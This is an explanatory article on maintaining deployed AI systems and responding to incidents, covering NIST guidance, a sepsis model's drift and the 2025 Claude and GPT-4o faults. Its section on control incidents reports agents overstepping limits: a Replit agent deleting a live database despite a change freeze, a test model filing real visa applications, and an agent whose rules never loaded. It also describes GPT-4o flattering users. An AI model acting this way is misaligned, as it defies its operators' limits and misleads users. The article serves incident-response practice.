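# Maintenance and Incident Response Teams for Deployed AI Systems

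## What these teams do and how the work differs from software maintenance

Maintenance teams for deployed AI systems monitor speed, cost and accuracy, install new versions and repair faults. Incident response teams detect, contain, investigate and recover from harmful events. With ordinary software, separate departments can often do this work with little contact. With AI systems, the departments work more closely together because an attack and a fault can look alike from outside, and either can make the system give answers or take actions that nobody wanted.

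### The staff

The engineers who maintain a model service have titles such as machine learning engineer or site reliability engineer. They measure the quality of its answers, edit its instructions and settings, and roll it back to an earlier version when a change has made it worse. Security staff usually work in two groups. The security operations centre (SOC) monitors alerts, often around the clock, and decides which ones need action. Once the SOC judges an alert to be an incident, the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) takes over. An incident commander directs the work on a single incident, assigns tasks and refers the largest decisions to executives.

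The standard American guide to this work is SP 800-61, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), calls the CSIRT's members incident handlers and the commander an incident lead. Handlers may be employees, contractors or outsiders on call, for instance from a parent company or a cloud provider. Lawyers, press officers and personnel managers also take part, as do the owners of the affected systems, who know best what to restore first. Executives may reserve the decision to shut down or rebuild a critical service. Nelson and colleagues recommend a written policy that sets out in advance who may disconnect or switch off which systems.

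Some of these expectations have become grading criteria for AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), part of an index that rates the companies' safety practices, lists an emergency plan with a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster, a live drill within the past year, and the ability to roll a model back worldwide within 12 hours. A security team can roll a model back only if maintenance engineers have kept an old version in working order.

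### The response cycle

NIST has published guidance on incidents since 1991, according to Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The 2012 edition presented incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. A separate team worked through the cycle when an incident occurred and usually finished within a day or two. By 2025, Nelson and colleagues write, incidents were frequent and recovery often took weeks or months, so the new edition spreads the work across the whole organisation. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework, still builds its workflow on the older phases.

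The 2025 cycle has six functions. Three of them go on all the time. Governing means setting policy and giving people authority. Identifying means knowing which systems, data and suppliers the organisation depends on and where they are weak. Protecting means limiting access, installing patches, keeping logs and making backups. The other three functions handle incidents. Staff detect an incident by collecting records from many sources and testing what they find against written criteria. They respond by ranking the incident, limiting its spread, finding and removing the cause, and telling those who need to know. They recover by checking that backup copies are clean, restoring systems from them, and declaring the incident over. Improvement is part of all six functions, and staff pass on each lesson as soon as they learn it, without waiting for a closing meeting.

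Most alerts never become incidents. The guide defines an event as anything observable on a computer system, such as a login, and an adverse event as one with a bad consequence. It defines an incident as an occurrence that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority", or that breaks or threatens to break the law, a security policy or acceptable-use rules. The second part of this definition does not require an outside attacker, which matters for AI agents.

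Nelson and colleagues regard ranking incidents as perhaps the most critical decision in the response process, and they warn against handling them in order of arrival. A team weighs how important the affected system is, what data it holds and how hard it will be to restore. It then has to decide how quickly to restore service, because a fast restoration can cut the investigation short. Containment, which stops an incident from spreading before its cause is known, gives the team time to decide. The guide suggests setting a time limit for each containment measure, such as a few hours for an emergency workaround and two weeks for a temporary one.

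### The parts of a deployed AI system

A response team can only contain problems in the parts of a system it knows about. A deployed AI system has other parts besides the model, and each can fail by accident or be attacked. The attacks in the table mostly follow examples that NIST staff gave at a workshop in May 2026 (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*).

| Part | What it is | How it can fail | How an attacker can harm it |
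|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training has fixed inside the model | A new version does worse at some tasks (a regression) | Theft, or a hidden trigger planted in the model |
| Training data | The examples from which the model learned | Current cases stop resembling the old ones (drift) | Poisoning with false examples, or extraction of private records |
| Prompts and settings | Standing instructions and adjustable values | An edit has side effects | Unauthorised changes through a stolen account |
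| Retrieved documents | Files the system fetches when a question arrives | A file is out of date or missing | Prompt injection: text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions |
| Tools and credentials | Programs the model can operate, with the accounts and keys they need | The model takes an action nobody requested | Use of a stolen key to enter connected systems |
| Servers | The machines and software that run the model | Overload or a faulty update | Intrusion, or tampering with a supplier's component |

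Every row of the table applies to an agent, an AI model connected to tools so that it can act as well as answer. To reconstruct what an agent did, investigators need telemetry, the records that a running system produces. An ordinary web log shows that a request arrived and the server replied, but that does little to explain why a model sent a file to a stranger. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends logs that nobody can alter without detection and that hold the prompts, the retrieved documents with their versions and sources, each tool call and its result, and synchronised times. Teams have to arrange this in advance. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government advisory body, warns that evidence of AI incidents can otherwise disappear.

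### How AI systems differ from conventional software

Engineers described many of the differences well before chatbots. In 2015 Sculley, Holt and colleagues published *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, which drew on their experience at Google with systems that chose advertisements or filtered spam. They borrowed the idea of technical debt, introduced by the programmer Ward Cunningham in 1992, that shortcuts taken to release software quickly create extra work later, and that this work grows the longer it is neglected. They argued that machine learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and a further set of their own. They estimated that as little as 5% of the code in a mature system might do any learning, while the rest moved data in and out.

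A language model can answer the same input differently each time because it usually picks each next word partly by chance. An engineer who repeats a customer's question may therefore get a good answer and conclude that nothing is wrong. Ordinary programs have intermittent faults too, but in a language model variation is normal. One passing test proves little, so teams have to run many examples and compare failure rates before and after a change. Training is also partly random, which Sculley and colleagues noted makes it hard to produce the same model twice.

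When an AI system fails, there may be no faulty line of code to fix. In a conventional program, an engineer who finds the bug can usually correct it and show that the correction works. Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents describes behaviour that emerges from a combination of training data, later adjustments to the model, the user's situation and retrieved text. An investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), written for In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves American intelligence agencies, says that finding the cause can take weeks. Brennen therefore wants every AI system to have a short-term plan, written before release, for containing it during those weeks. For an agent, suitable measures suggested in *SoK* are pausing its tools, letting it propose actions without carrying them out, or requiring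 a person's approval for each action.

Behaviour also depends on data, which can change while the code stays the same. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a shop that adopts new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its system. The model continues to rely on the old numbers for some products, so its predictions go wrong when somebody deletes the code that fills them in a year later. A compiler can list the code a program depends on, but comparable tools for data were rare. Data also changes because customers, prices and diseases change, and a threshold that separated spam from ordinary mail last year may now be wrong.

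Tests before release cannot catch this, so Sculley and colleagues recommended monitoring the live system. One check compares predictions with what later happened. If a model flags 2% of payments as fraudulent and investigators confirm fraud in 5%, the mismatch needs attention. This check is useful but crude, since a model that always predicted the average would pass it. Another check limits how many actions the system may take, such as how many messages a filter may block, and triggers an alarm when the system reaches the limit. The alarm also helps with security, because it goes off whether the cause is drift or an intruder.

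Changing one part of a deployed AI system alters results elsewhere, which Sculley and colleagues called "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input begin to follow a different pattern, retraining may change the weight the model gives to all the others. Improving one of several models that work together can make their joint result worse if its remaining errors now coincide with those of the others. The damage can also spread beyond the system, since another team may be using the model's output in its own software without having told anyone. Emergency repairs carry the same risk. A new instruction that blocks an attack may also make the model refuse legitimate requests, and responders can find this out only by testing the model again.

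The model often belongs to a supplier. A company that rents a language model over the internet cannot inspect the weights or the training data, and may learn of a change only through its effects. Sculley and colleagues described the same problem within a single company, where one team's improvement to a data source could disrupt another team's model. They suggested keeping a frozen copy of the source until someone had checked the new version, though this meant using older data. A supplier's customers can do something similar only if the supplier keeps old versions of the model available. Nelson and colleagues advise specifying in the contract who is responsible for what, including who may switch off a service in an emergency. Depending on a supplier also has an advantage, because a supplier with many customers may notice an attack before any one of them does.

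Conventional programs try to keep instructions separate from the data they process, but a language model receives both as text. It can therefore treat ordinary text in an email, web page or support ticket as a command, which can set off an incident. The Isle of Man centre points out that the possible damage grows when the model has access to mail, files or business systems.

### What stays the same

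Much of the work would be familiar to any system administrator. Intruders still use stolen passwords and unpatched flaws, and responders still cancel credentials, install patches, reduce access rights and read logs. An AI agent's account is a non-human identity, meaning an account, key or token that gives software access to a system. Like any automated program's account, it needs an owner, narrow permissions and a way to cancel it quickly. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* calls traditional safeguards such as firewalls and malware detection essential, though possibly insufficient against an AI system that has escaped its limits.

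Established backup practice also applies to new kinds of failure. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), an analysis of 30 episodes that users of coding agents reported publicly, describes an agent whose rules loaded only when it opened files through one particular tool. The agent edited files another way, so the rules never took effect, and a corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed. The routine defence is to check a backup for damage before restoring from it, which Nelson and colleagues recommend for every kind of incident.

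Conventional software has hidden interactions too. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Several of the differences above are matters of degree, but it is harder to find an equivalent in older software for a fault with no line of code to correct.

### Attacks, harms and malfunctions

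Who should handle a problem depends on whether the AI system is under attack, is causing harm to others, or has simply stopped working properly.

An AI cybersecurity incident is an event in which the AI system is the target. NIST's working definition comes from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) works with companies. As Raunak and Cihon quote it, the definition covers an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers or is about to endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, other systems that the AI system enables or creates, or information stored on any of them. An attacker's use of AI does not by itself qualify. According to Nelson's slides, a fraudulent email made more convincing with a model's help falls outside the definition.

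NIST's working definition of an AI-induced incident is one in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. The category includes criminals using a model to plan an attack, a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions, and failures in critical infrastructure. It excludes cases where someone compromised the system's security. Investigators need different facts for AI-induced incidents than for security incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that security work needs information about the attacker because it defends an AI system against malicious outsiders, while safety work protects people from harm by the system.

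Maintenance engineers handle ordinary malfunctions, such as a slow reply or a wrong answer that a user catches. But whether an error counts as an incident depends on the definition. If an assistant suggests a dangerous dose of a drug and a nurse spots the mistake, the case is not an incident under NIST's definition, which requires that harm occurred, but it is under Brennen's, which includes potential harm. The broader definition is more useful to a team that wants to prevent the next error, since the same mistake could injure a patient if nobody notices it.

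NIST's two categories do not separate out control incidents, in which an AI agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) recounts how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database although its user had ordered a freeze on all changes. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026, none of which the department processed.

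Such events fit NIST's category of AI-induced incidents if they cause harm. They can also meet the general definition of a cybersecurity incident, because an agent that ignores its limits may break a security policy, and entering a system without permission is an intrusion whatever the agent was trying to do. The available counts do not give a rate for everyday use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, documented 44 cases at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety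 filters, and one model took 17 of the 19 actions.

A control incident is also much less serious than a loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses "loss of control" for a hypothetical state in which the operator can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what the system does. Replit's user and Anthropic's testers found out about their incidents late, but they could still stop the agent.

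In 2021 In-Q-Tel, working with the firm BNH.AI, examined 169 AI incidents that the media had reported between 1988 and 2021. According to Brennen, 95% of them, all but eight or nine, were unintentional, meaning that they involved no attacker. These included drift, discrimination, user error and decisions that the system had no authority to make.

Press reports are a weak sample of AI incidents. Journalists hear about a biased hiring tool or a crashed car because the people affected can see the harm, but a company whose model is stolen has reasons to keep quiet. A slow decline in accuracy seldom makes news either, so press reports miss some attacks and some accidental failures. Later collections have the same weakness. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* explains that the AI Incident Database takes its reports from the popular, trade and academic press, and CSET's *The Mechanisms of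 AI Harm* sorted more than 200 of the database's cases into intentional and unintentional harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* adds that public records leave out sensitive material that could explain the cause, such as an agent's written reasoning. Some attacks may therefore have been recorded as accidents.

In-Q-Tel's count also stops before ChatGPT and before agents came into wide use. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. An entry in a company's own records is a much smaller unit than a newspaper story, so the totals are not directly comparable, but they make it implausible that the 169 cases represent the current mix of incidents.

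The 95% figure shows that much of the known harm came from causes that security staff do not normally look for, but it does not estimate how often attackers are at work today. A CSIRT that searched only for an intruder would have found none in about 160 of the 169 cases. To explain those cases, it would have needed maintenance staff who knew what data the model had received, which version was running and what had changed the week before.

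## A hospital's sepsis alarm: maintaining a model after its patients change

A model can become less useful even if nobody attacks or alters it, whereas the chatbots that got worse in 2025 did so after changes on the supplier's side. The best-known example comes from the University of Michigan's hospital, which used software to warn staff of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other illnesses.

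The software, the Epic Sepsis Model, came from Epic Systems, which also sells the electronic patient record system used in many American hospitals. The model read each patient's record every 20 minutes and produced a score from 0 to 100. A hospital committee had set alerts to trigger at a score of 6 or more, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

### The pause in April 2020

Nurses were the first to notice the problem, reporting during the first wave of Covid-19 that sepsis alerts had risen to levels that felt untenable (University of Michigan, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). The hospital stopped the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient. Its clinical AI committee, chaired by the doctor and data scientist Karandeep Singh, made the decision.

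Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) discussed the alarm in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine that Singh co-signed. They called the additional alerts spurious and blamed the pandemic. Fever had been a clue to bacterial sepsis, but many patients now had a fever because of a virus.

The later evidence for a sharp rise in alerts is good, but the evidence that more of them were false is weak. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts at four health systems, including Michigan's, in a week shortly before each system's first Covid case and a week shortly after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. But alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, and the share of patients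 who set one off rose from 9% to 21%. The cancellations explain part of the higher share, since people awaiting routine surgery seldom trigger a sepsis alert. But even if none of the absent patients would have triggered one, the share would have reached only 14%, so the patients who remained or arrived were setting off more alerts than before.

Those patients were also sicker, so some of the new alerts may have been correct, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which the model ranked patients about equally well with and without Covid, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. This can happen if the model gives all patients higher scores but keeps them in the right order, because many more of them then reach the fixed threshold of 6. Even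 a correct alert could burden the nurses, since the hospital's procedures for responding to one assumed bacterial sepsis and might not have suited a Covid patient.

None of these accounts describes how staff looked for sepsis while the alerts were off. Kamran and colleagues provide indirect evidence from 77,582 stays at the hospital between October 2018 and December 2020. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids or relevant tests before the patient met the formal criteria. The model had flagged only about one case in five by the time of the first such order. Clinicians therefore probably missed few early warnings because of the pause, although we cannot tell from these figures how it affected patients.

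### A weak model before the pandemic

Singh and other Michigan researchers, led by Andrew Wong, had meanwhile tested the model on older records. They published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by the American heart and lung institute that funded the work, gives the main numbers. The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients over ten months in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%, although it issued alerts in 18% of all stays. That comes to roughly 6,900 stays with an alert, of which 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis.

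The test also used a measure called the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. Michigan's result was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh traced the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria close to those of the federal health agencies and excluded scores from after clinicians had acted.

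The result depended heavily on when the scores were taken. When Kamran and colleagues counted every score up to discharge, the area under the curve was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and to 0.47, no better than chance, when they counted only scores from before the first order for treatment or tests. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so some of its apparent skill came from clinicians who had already recognised the illness.

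Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the company said Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. This is a fair point about the number of alerts, but the area under the curve does not depend on any threshold, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. Epic also pointed to a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* reports that patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland received antibiotics sooner with the alerts. A system that ranks patients poorly can still be useful, because an alert can also speed up treatment that a doctor was already considering.

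All the patients in the 2021 test came before the pandemic, so Covid cannot explain the results. A team that has not measured a model on its own patients at the start has no baseline for telling whether a bad month is a decline or the model's usual performance.

### Two kinds of drift

Drift can change the inputs or how they relate to outcomes. In input drift, the mix of cases changes, but a patient with given readings is as likely to have the disease as before. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a city hospital that buys rural clinics and begins to admit different patients. Mathematically, p(x), the distribution of the inputs x, changes, while p(y | x), the probability of outcome y given those inputs, stays the same.

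Concept drift is a change in p(y | x). Statins, which lower cholesterol, made older models of heart disease inaccurate because patients with the same readings were now at lower risk. In April 2020 hospitals probably had both problems: more of their patients were severely ill, and a fever was weaker evidence of bacterial infection.

Changes in record-keeping can look like changes in patients. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care. Its accuracy dropped suddenly when the hospital replaced its data software, because the new program recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Adjusting the input format allowed the model to work with both programs. When American hospitals adopted a new set of diagnosis codes, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnosis categories abruptly rose or fell by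 more than 20%. New payment rules for sepsis caused recorded cases of severe sepsis to rise 2.8-fold almost overnight. A maintenance team therefore has to hear about software updates and billing changes as well as new diseases.

Drift can also be so slow that nobody complains. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model built on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, it missed one more case among the 11 with sepsis and gave seven more false alarms among the 89 without.

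### The population stability index

A common way to detect input drift is the population stability index, which lenders use to check whether new borrowers resemble those on whom they built a credit score. An engineer divides an input, or the model's own score, into ranges called bins and compares the share of cases in each bin then and now. With e as the old share and a as the new one, the index is the sum over all bins of

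(a − e) × ln(a / e)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each term is zero if the share has not changed and positive if it has moved in either direction. The table works through an example with three bins.

| Bin | Old share (e) | New share (a) | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.51 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
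| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | | | 0.24 |

A conventional rule of thumb is that an index below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 is worth checking, and a higher one indicates a major change. Small samples push the index up by chance, and if a bin is empty, the index can't be calculated without an adjustment.

The index can signal a problem even when the model's alerts are as accurate as before. Suppose the bins in the table are ranges of body temperature, the model alerts on everyone in the high bin, and 20% of those patients have sepsis. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 used to trigger an alert, and 40 of them had sepsis. After the shift, 400 trigger an alert, and 80 of them have sepsis. One alert in five is still correct, even though the index is 0.24. The warning is useful anyway, because the nurses now have twice as many alerts to answer.

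The index can also fail to rise when accuracy collapses. Suppose the shares remain at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 while a new virus replaces other causes of fever, so that only 5% of the patients in the high bin have sepsis. The index is zero because no share has moved, yet only one alert in twenty is now correct. The formula does not include outcomes, so it cannot detect concept drift unless the inputs also shift.

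The index can understate a large change when its bins are coarse. For the 24-hospital count, with just two bins, patients who triggered an alert and patients who did not, the index for those weeks is about 0.10, at the bottom of the range worth investigating. Finer bins could have produced a higher value, but an engineer relying on the two-bin figure might have seen little urgency in a change that nurses found unmanageable. A plain count of alerts per day would have been more useful, along with an easy way for nurses to report problems. Finlayson and colleagues recommend such a channel and want the committee to tell staff what it has done about each report.

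### Waiting for the outcomes

Measuring accuracy directly requires outcome labels, or records of which patients had sepsis. Many researchers now define a case as one with a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, plus signs of organ failure within set periods around them. A hospital may need days to establish this, and by then its nurses have answered hundreds of alerts.

A patient whom nobody tests or treats for infection does not meet the criteria for sepsis, and so is labeled as not having it even if the model was right to raise the alarm. The model can also influence its own labels. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which help the patient meet the criteria and make the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, acknowledge both problems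 in their data and say the second has no standard solution.

Weekly case counts are also small. Michigan recorded 1,345 usable sepsis cases in the four months of that study, or about 78 a week. If a model catches 60% of cases, an estimate from a single week has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a real fall to 50% could be mistaken for chance variation. Teams therefore check inputs and alert counts daily but measure accuracy over months. They may also have doctors review a sample of records, including those of patients who triggered no alert.

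### Retraining, replacing and switching off

The right repair depends on the cause. If the ranking is still good but the scores are too high, engineers can raise the alert threshold or recalibrate the scores, which means adjusting them to match the observed risk. If the inputs now mean something different, engineers have to retrain the model on recent patients or redesign it. Both kinds of repair require labelled cases, which were scarce a month into the pandemic. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) notes that the first version of Epic's model had fixed coefficients. Michigan could therefore change the threshold or stop the alerts, but it could not retrain the model for its new patients.

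A hospital can switch off the alerts but keep the model scoring patients in the background, so that engineers can compare the scores with later outcomes and decide whether to bring the alerts back. The Michigan hospital had resumed alerts from the first version of its model by the time it moved to the second in November 2024.

Epic released that second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. The 2026 test by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it this way. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a threshold copied from another hospital could be badly wrong.

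False alarms remain common. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, with the lowest figure at Michigan. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. The study did not examine whether the new version saves lives. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still had the first.

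Hospitals' monitoring has improved less evenly. In a national survey published in Health Affairs in January 2025, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues found that 61% of American hospitals using predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients' data. Some large hospitals have created senior posts for this work. Singh, for example, is now chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health (*From Clinician to Chief Health AI Officer*, NEJM AI, 2025).

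Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* now sets out a procedure for new models, which run in the background for six months before the committee decides whether clinicians should see their output. Every proposal needs a technical owner, and at least six of nine departments, including nursing, ethics and information technology, must be present for a vote. The charter covers approving a model in much more detail than stopping one. It does not name anyone who may switch off a model between the committee's monthly meetings, although NIST's guidance on incidents advises organisations to settle this kind of authority beforehand.

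### Changes approved in advance

A supplier may need permission to retrain a medical model. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under this rule, a model that needs regular updates would either go through repeated reviews or become outdated. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans, which list the changes a manufacturer intends to make. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

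In its final guidance on such plans for AI, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks for three parts. The first is a description of each planned change, such as retraining on a hospital's own patients once a year, including whether it will apply everywhere or only at particular sites. The second is a protocol covering where the new data will come from, what will trigger retraining, which tests the new version must pass and how it will reach users. The third is an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. A change outside the plan, such as a new medical purpose, generally needs a fresh application.

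The guidance specifies tasks and leaves job titles to the manufacturer. Someone with clinical knowledge has to decide how to determine each test patient's true outcome. Data engineers have to keep the test cases away from those who train the model, since training on those cases would make the model look better than it is. Statisticians compare the new version with the old, both overall and within separate groups of patients. Quality staff check that the work followed the protocol, and support staff tell hospitals what has changed.

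The records must let an inspector trace the same steps, from the origin of the data through the model version and test results to the decision to release. If a new version fails a test, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The law also allows the FDA to require updated labelling and a notice to users if the device does not work as the plan intended.

These plans apply only to products that the FDA reviews as medical devices, and Epic's first sepsis model reached hospitals without such a review. They also work best for changes that a manufacturer can foresee. A plan for yearly retraining would have helped little in April 2020, when Michigan had only a few weeks of data on Covid patients. The hospital did not need the FDA's permission to stop the alerts.

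## Claude and ChatGPT in 2025: faults that no attacker caused

The best-documented chatbot faults of 2025 followed changes by the supplier, unlike the trouble with Michigan's sepsis model. Anthropic changed the systems that run its Claude models, and OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Neither company's tests caught the problem before release, and each later published a postmortem, a written account of what had happened and what it would change.

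### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that the company's engineers could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. They began investigating in late August and found three faults in the servers and software that run the models.

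Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Customers use Claude through Anthropic's own service, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. A fault could therefore affect some customers badly and others not at all.

The longest-lasting fault was a routing error. From 5 August, some short requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for a coming feature, a million-token context window, which would let the model take in a million words or parts of words at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how work was spread among servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation usually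 went to the same kind of server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Engineers released a corrected routing program on 4 September. By 16 September they had installed it everywhere except Bedrock, where installation was still under way.

A second fault put stray characters into answers. On 25 August, engineers installed a wrong setting on the TPU servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the reply, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers identified the setting and reversed the change. Anthropic did not say what share of requests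 was affected, only that a small subset of users saw such characters.

The remaining fault was the hardest to explain. Claude calculates a probability for every candidate token before choosing one. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes lost the most probable token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so two steps could identify different tokens as the most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove this mismatch and, believing the problem solved, took the workaround out. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens. With certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests, the search returned completely wrong results.

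The rewritten code went live on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). Anthropic confirmed the effect only in Haiku 3.5, a small model, and again did not publish the share of requests affected. Engineers reversed the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. They could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. For a lasting fix, they replaced the approximate search with an exact one, which had become much faster than it once was.

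Anthropic had checked its releases with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trials on small groups of users. Anthropic says the benchmarks did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still end in a correct result. The search bug also came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could trigger it on one attempt and not on the next.

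Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not read the bad answers they were trying to explain. But these rules account for only part of the delay, because the engineers could have found the routing error without reading any text, by counting the short requests on servers meant for long ones. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in how requests were distributed among servers.

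Outright failures are much easier to notice than poor answers, because a failed request returns an error code that a monitoring program can count, while a poor answer returns the same code as a good one. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to fail at 17:23 UTC. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records a public notice six minutes later and a return to normal at 19:20. A similar failure occurred at OpenAI on 3 February 2026, when a configuration change put an unexpected type of data into a critical part of ChatGPT. OpenAI had most regions working again within 51 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). At its peak, the routing error affected a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests than the roughly 10% that failed in the June incident, yet it took a month to correct.

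### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI's fault was in the model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some relied on it for personal advice.

The problem came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, receives scores and becomes more likely to write high-scoring answers. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that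 each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Sculley and colleagues had warned about this kind of interaction ten years earlier.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small number of users who received the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, said that its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they did not mention sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's researchers had studied related problems, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy.

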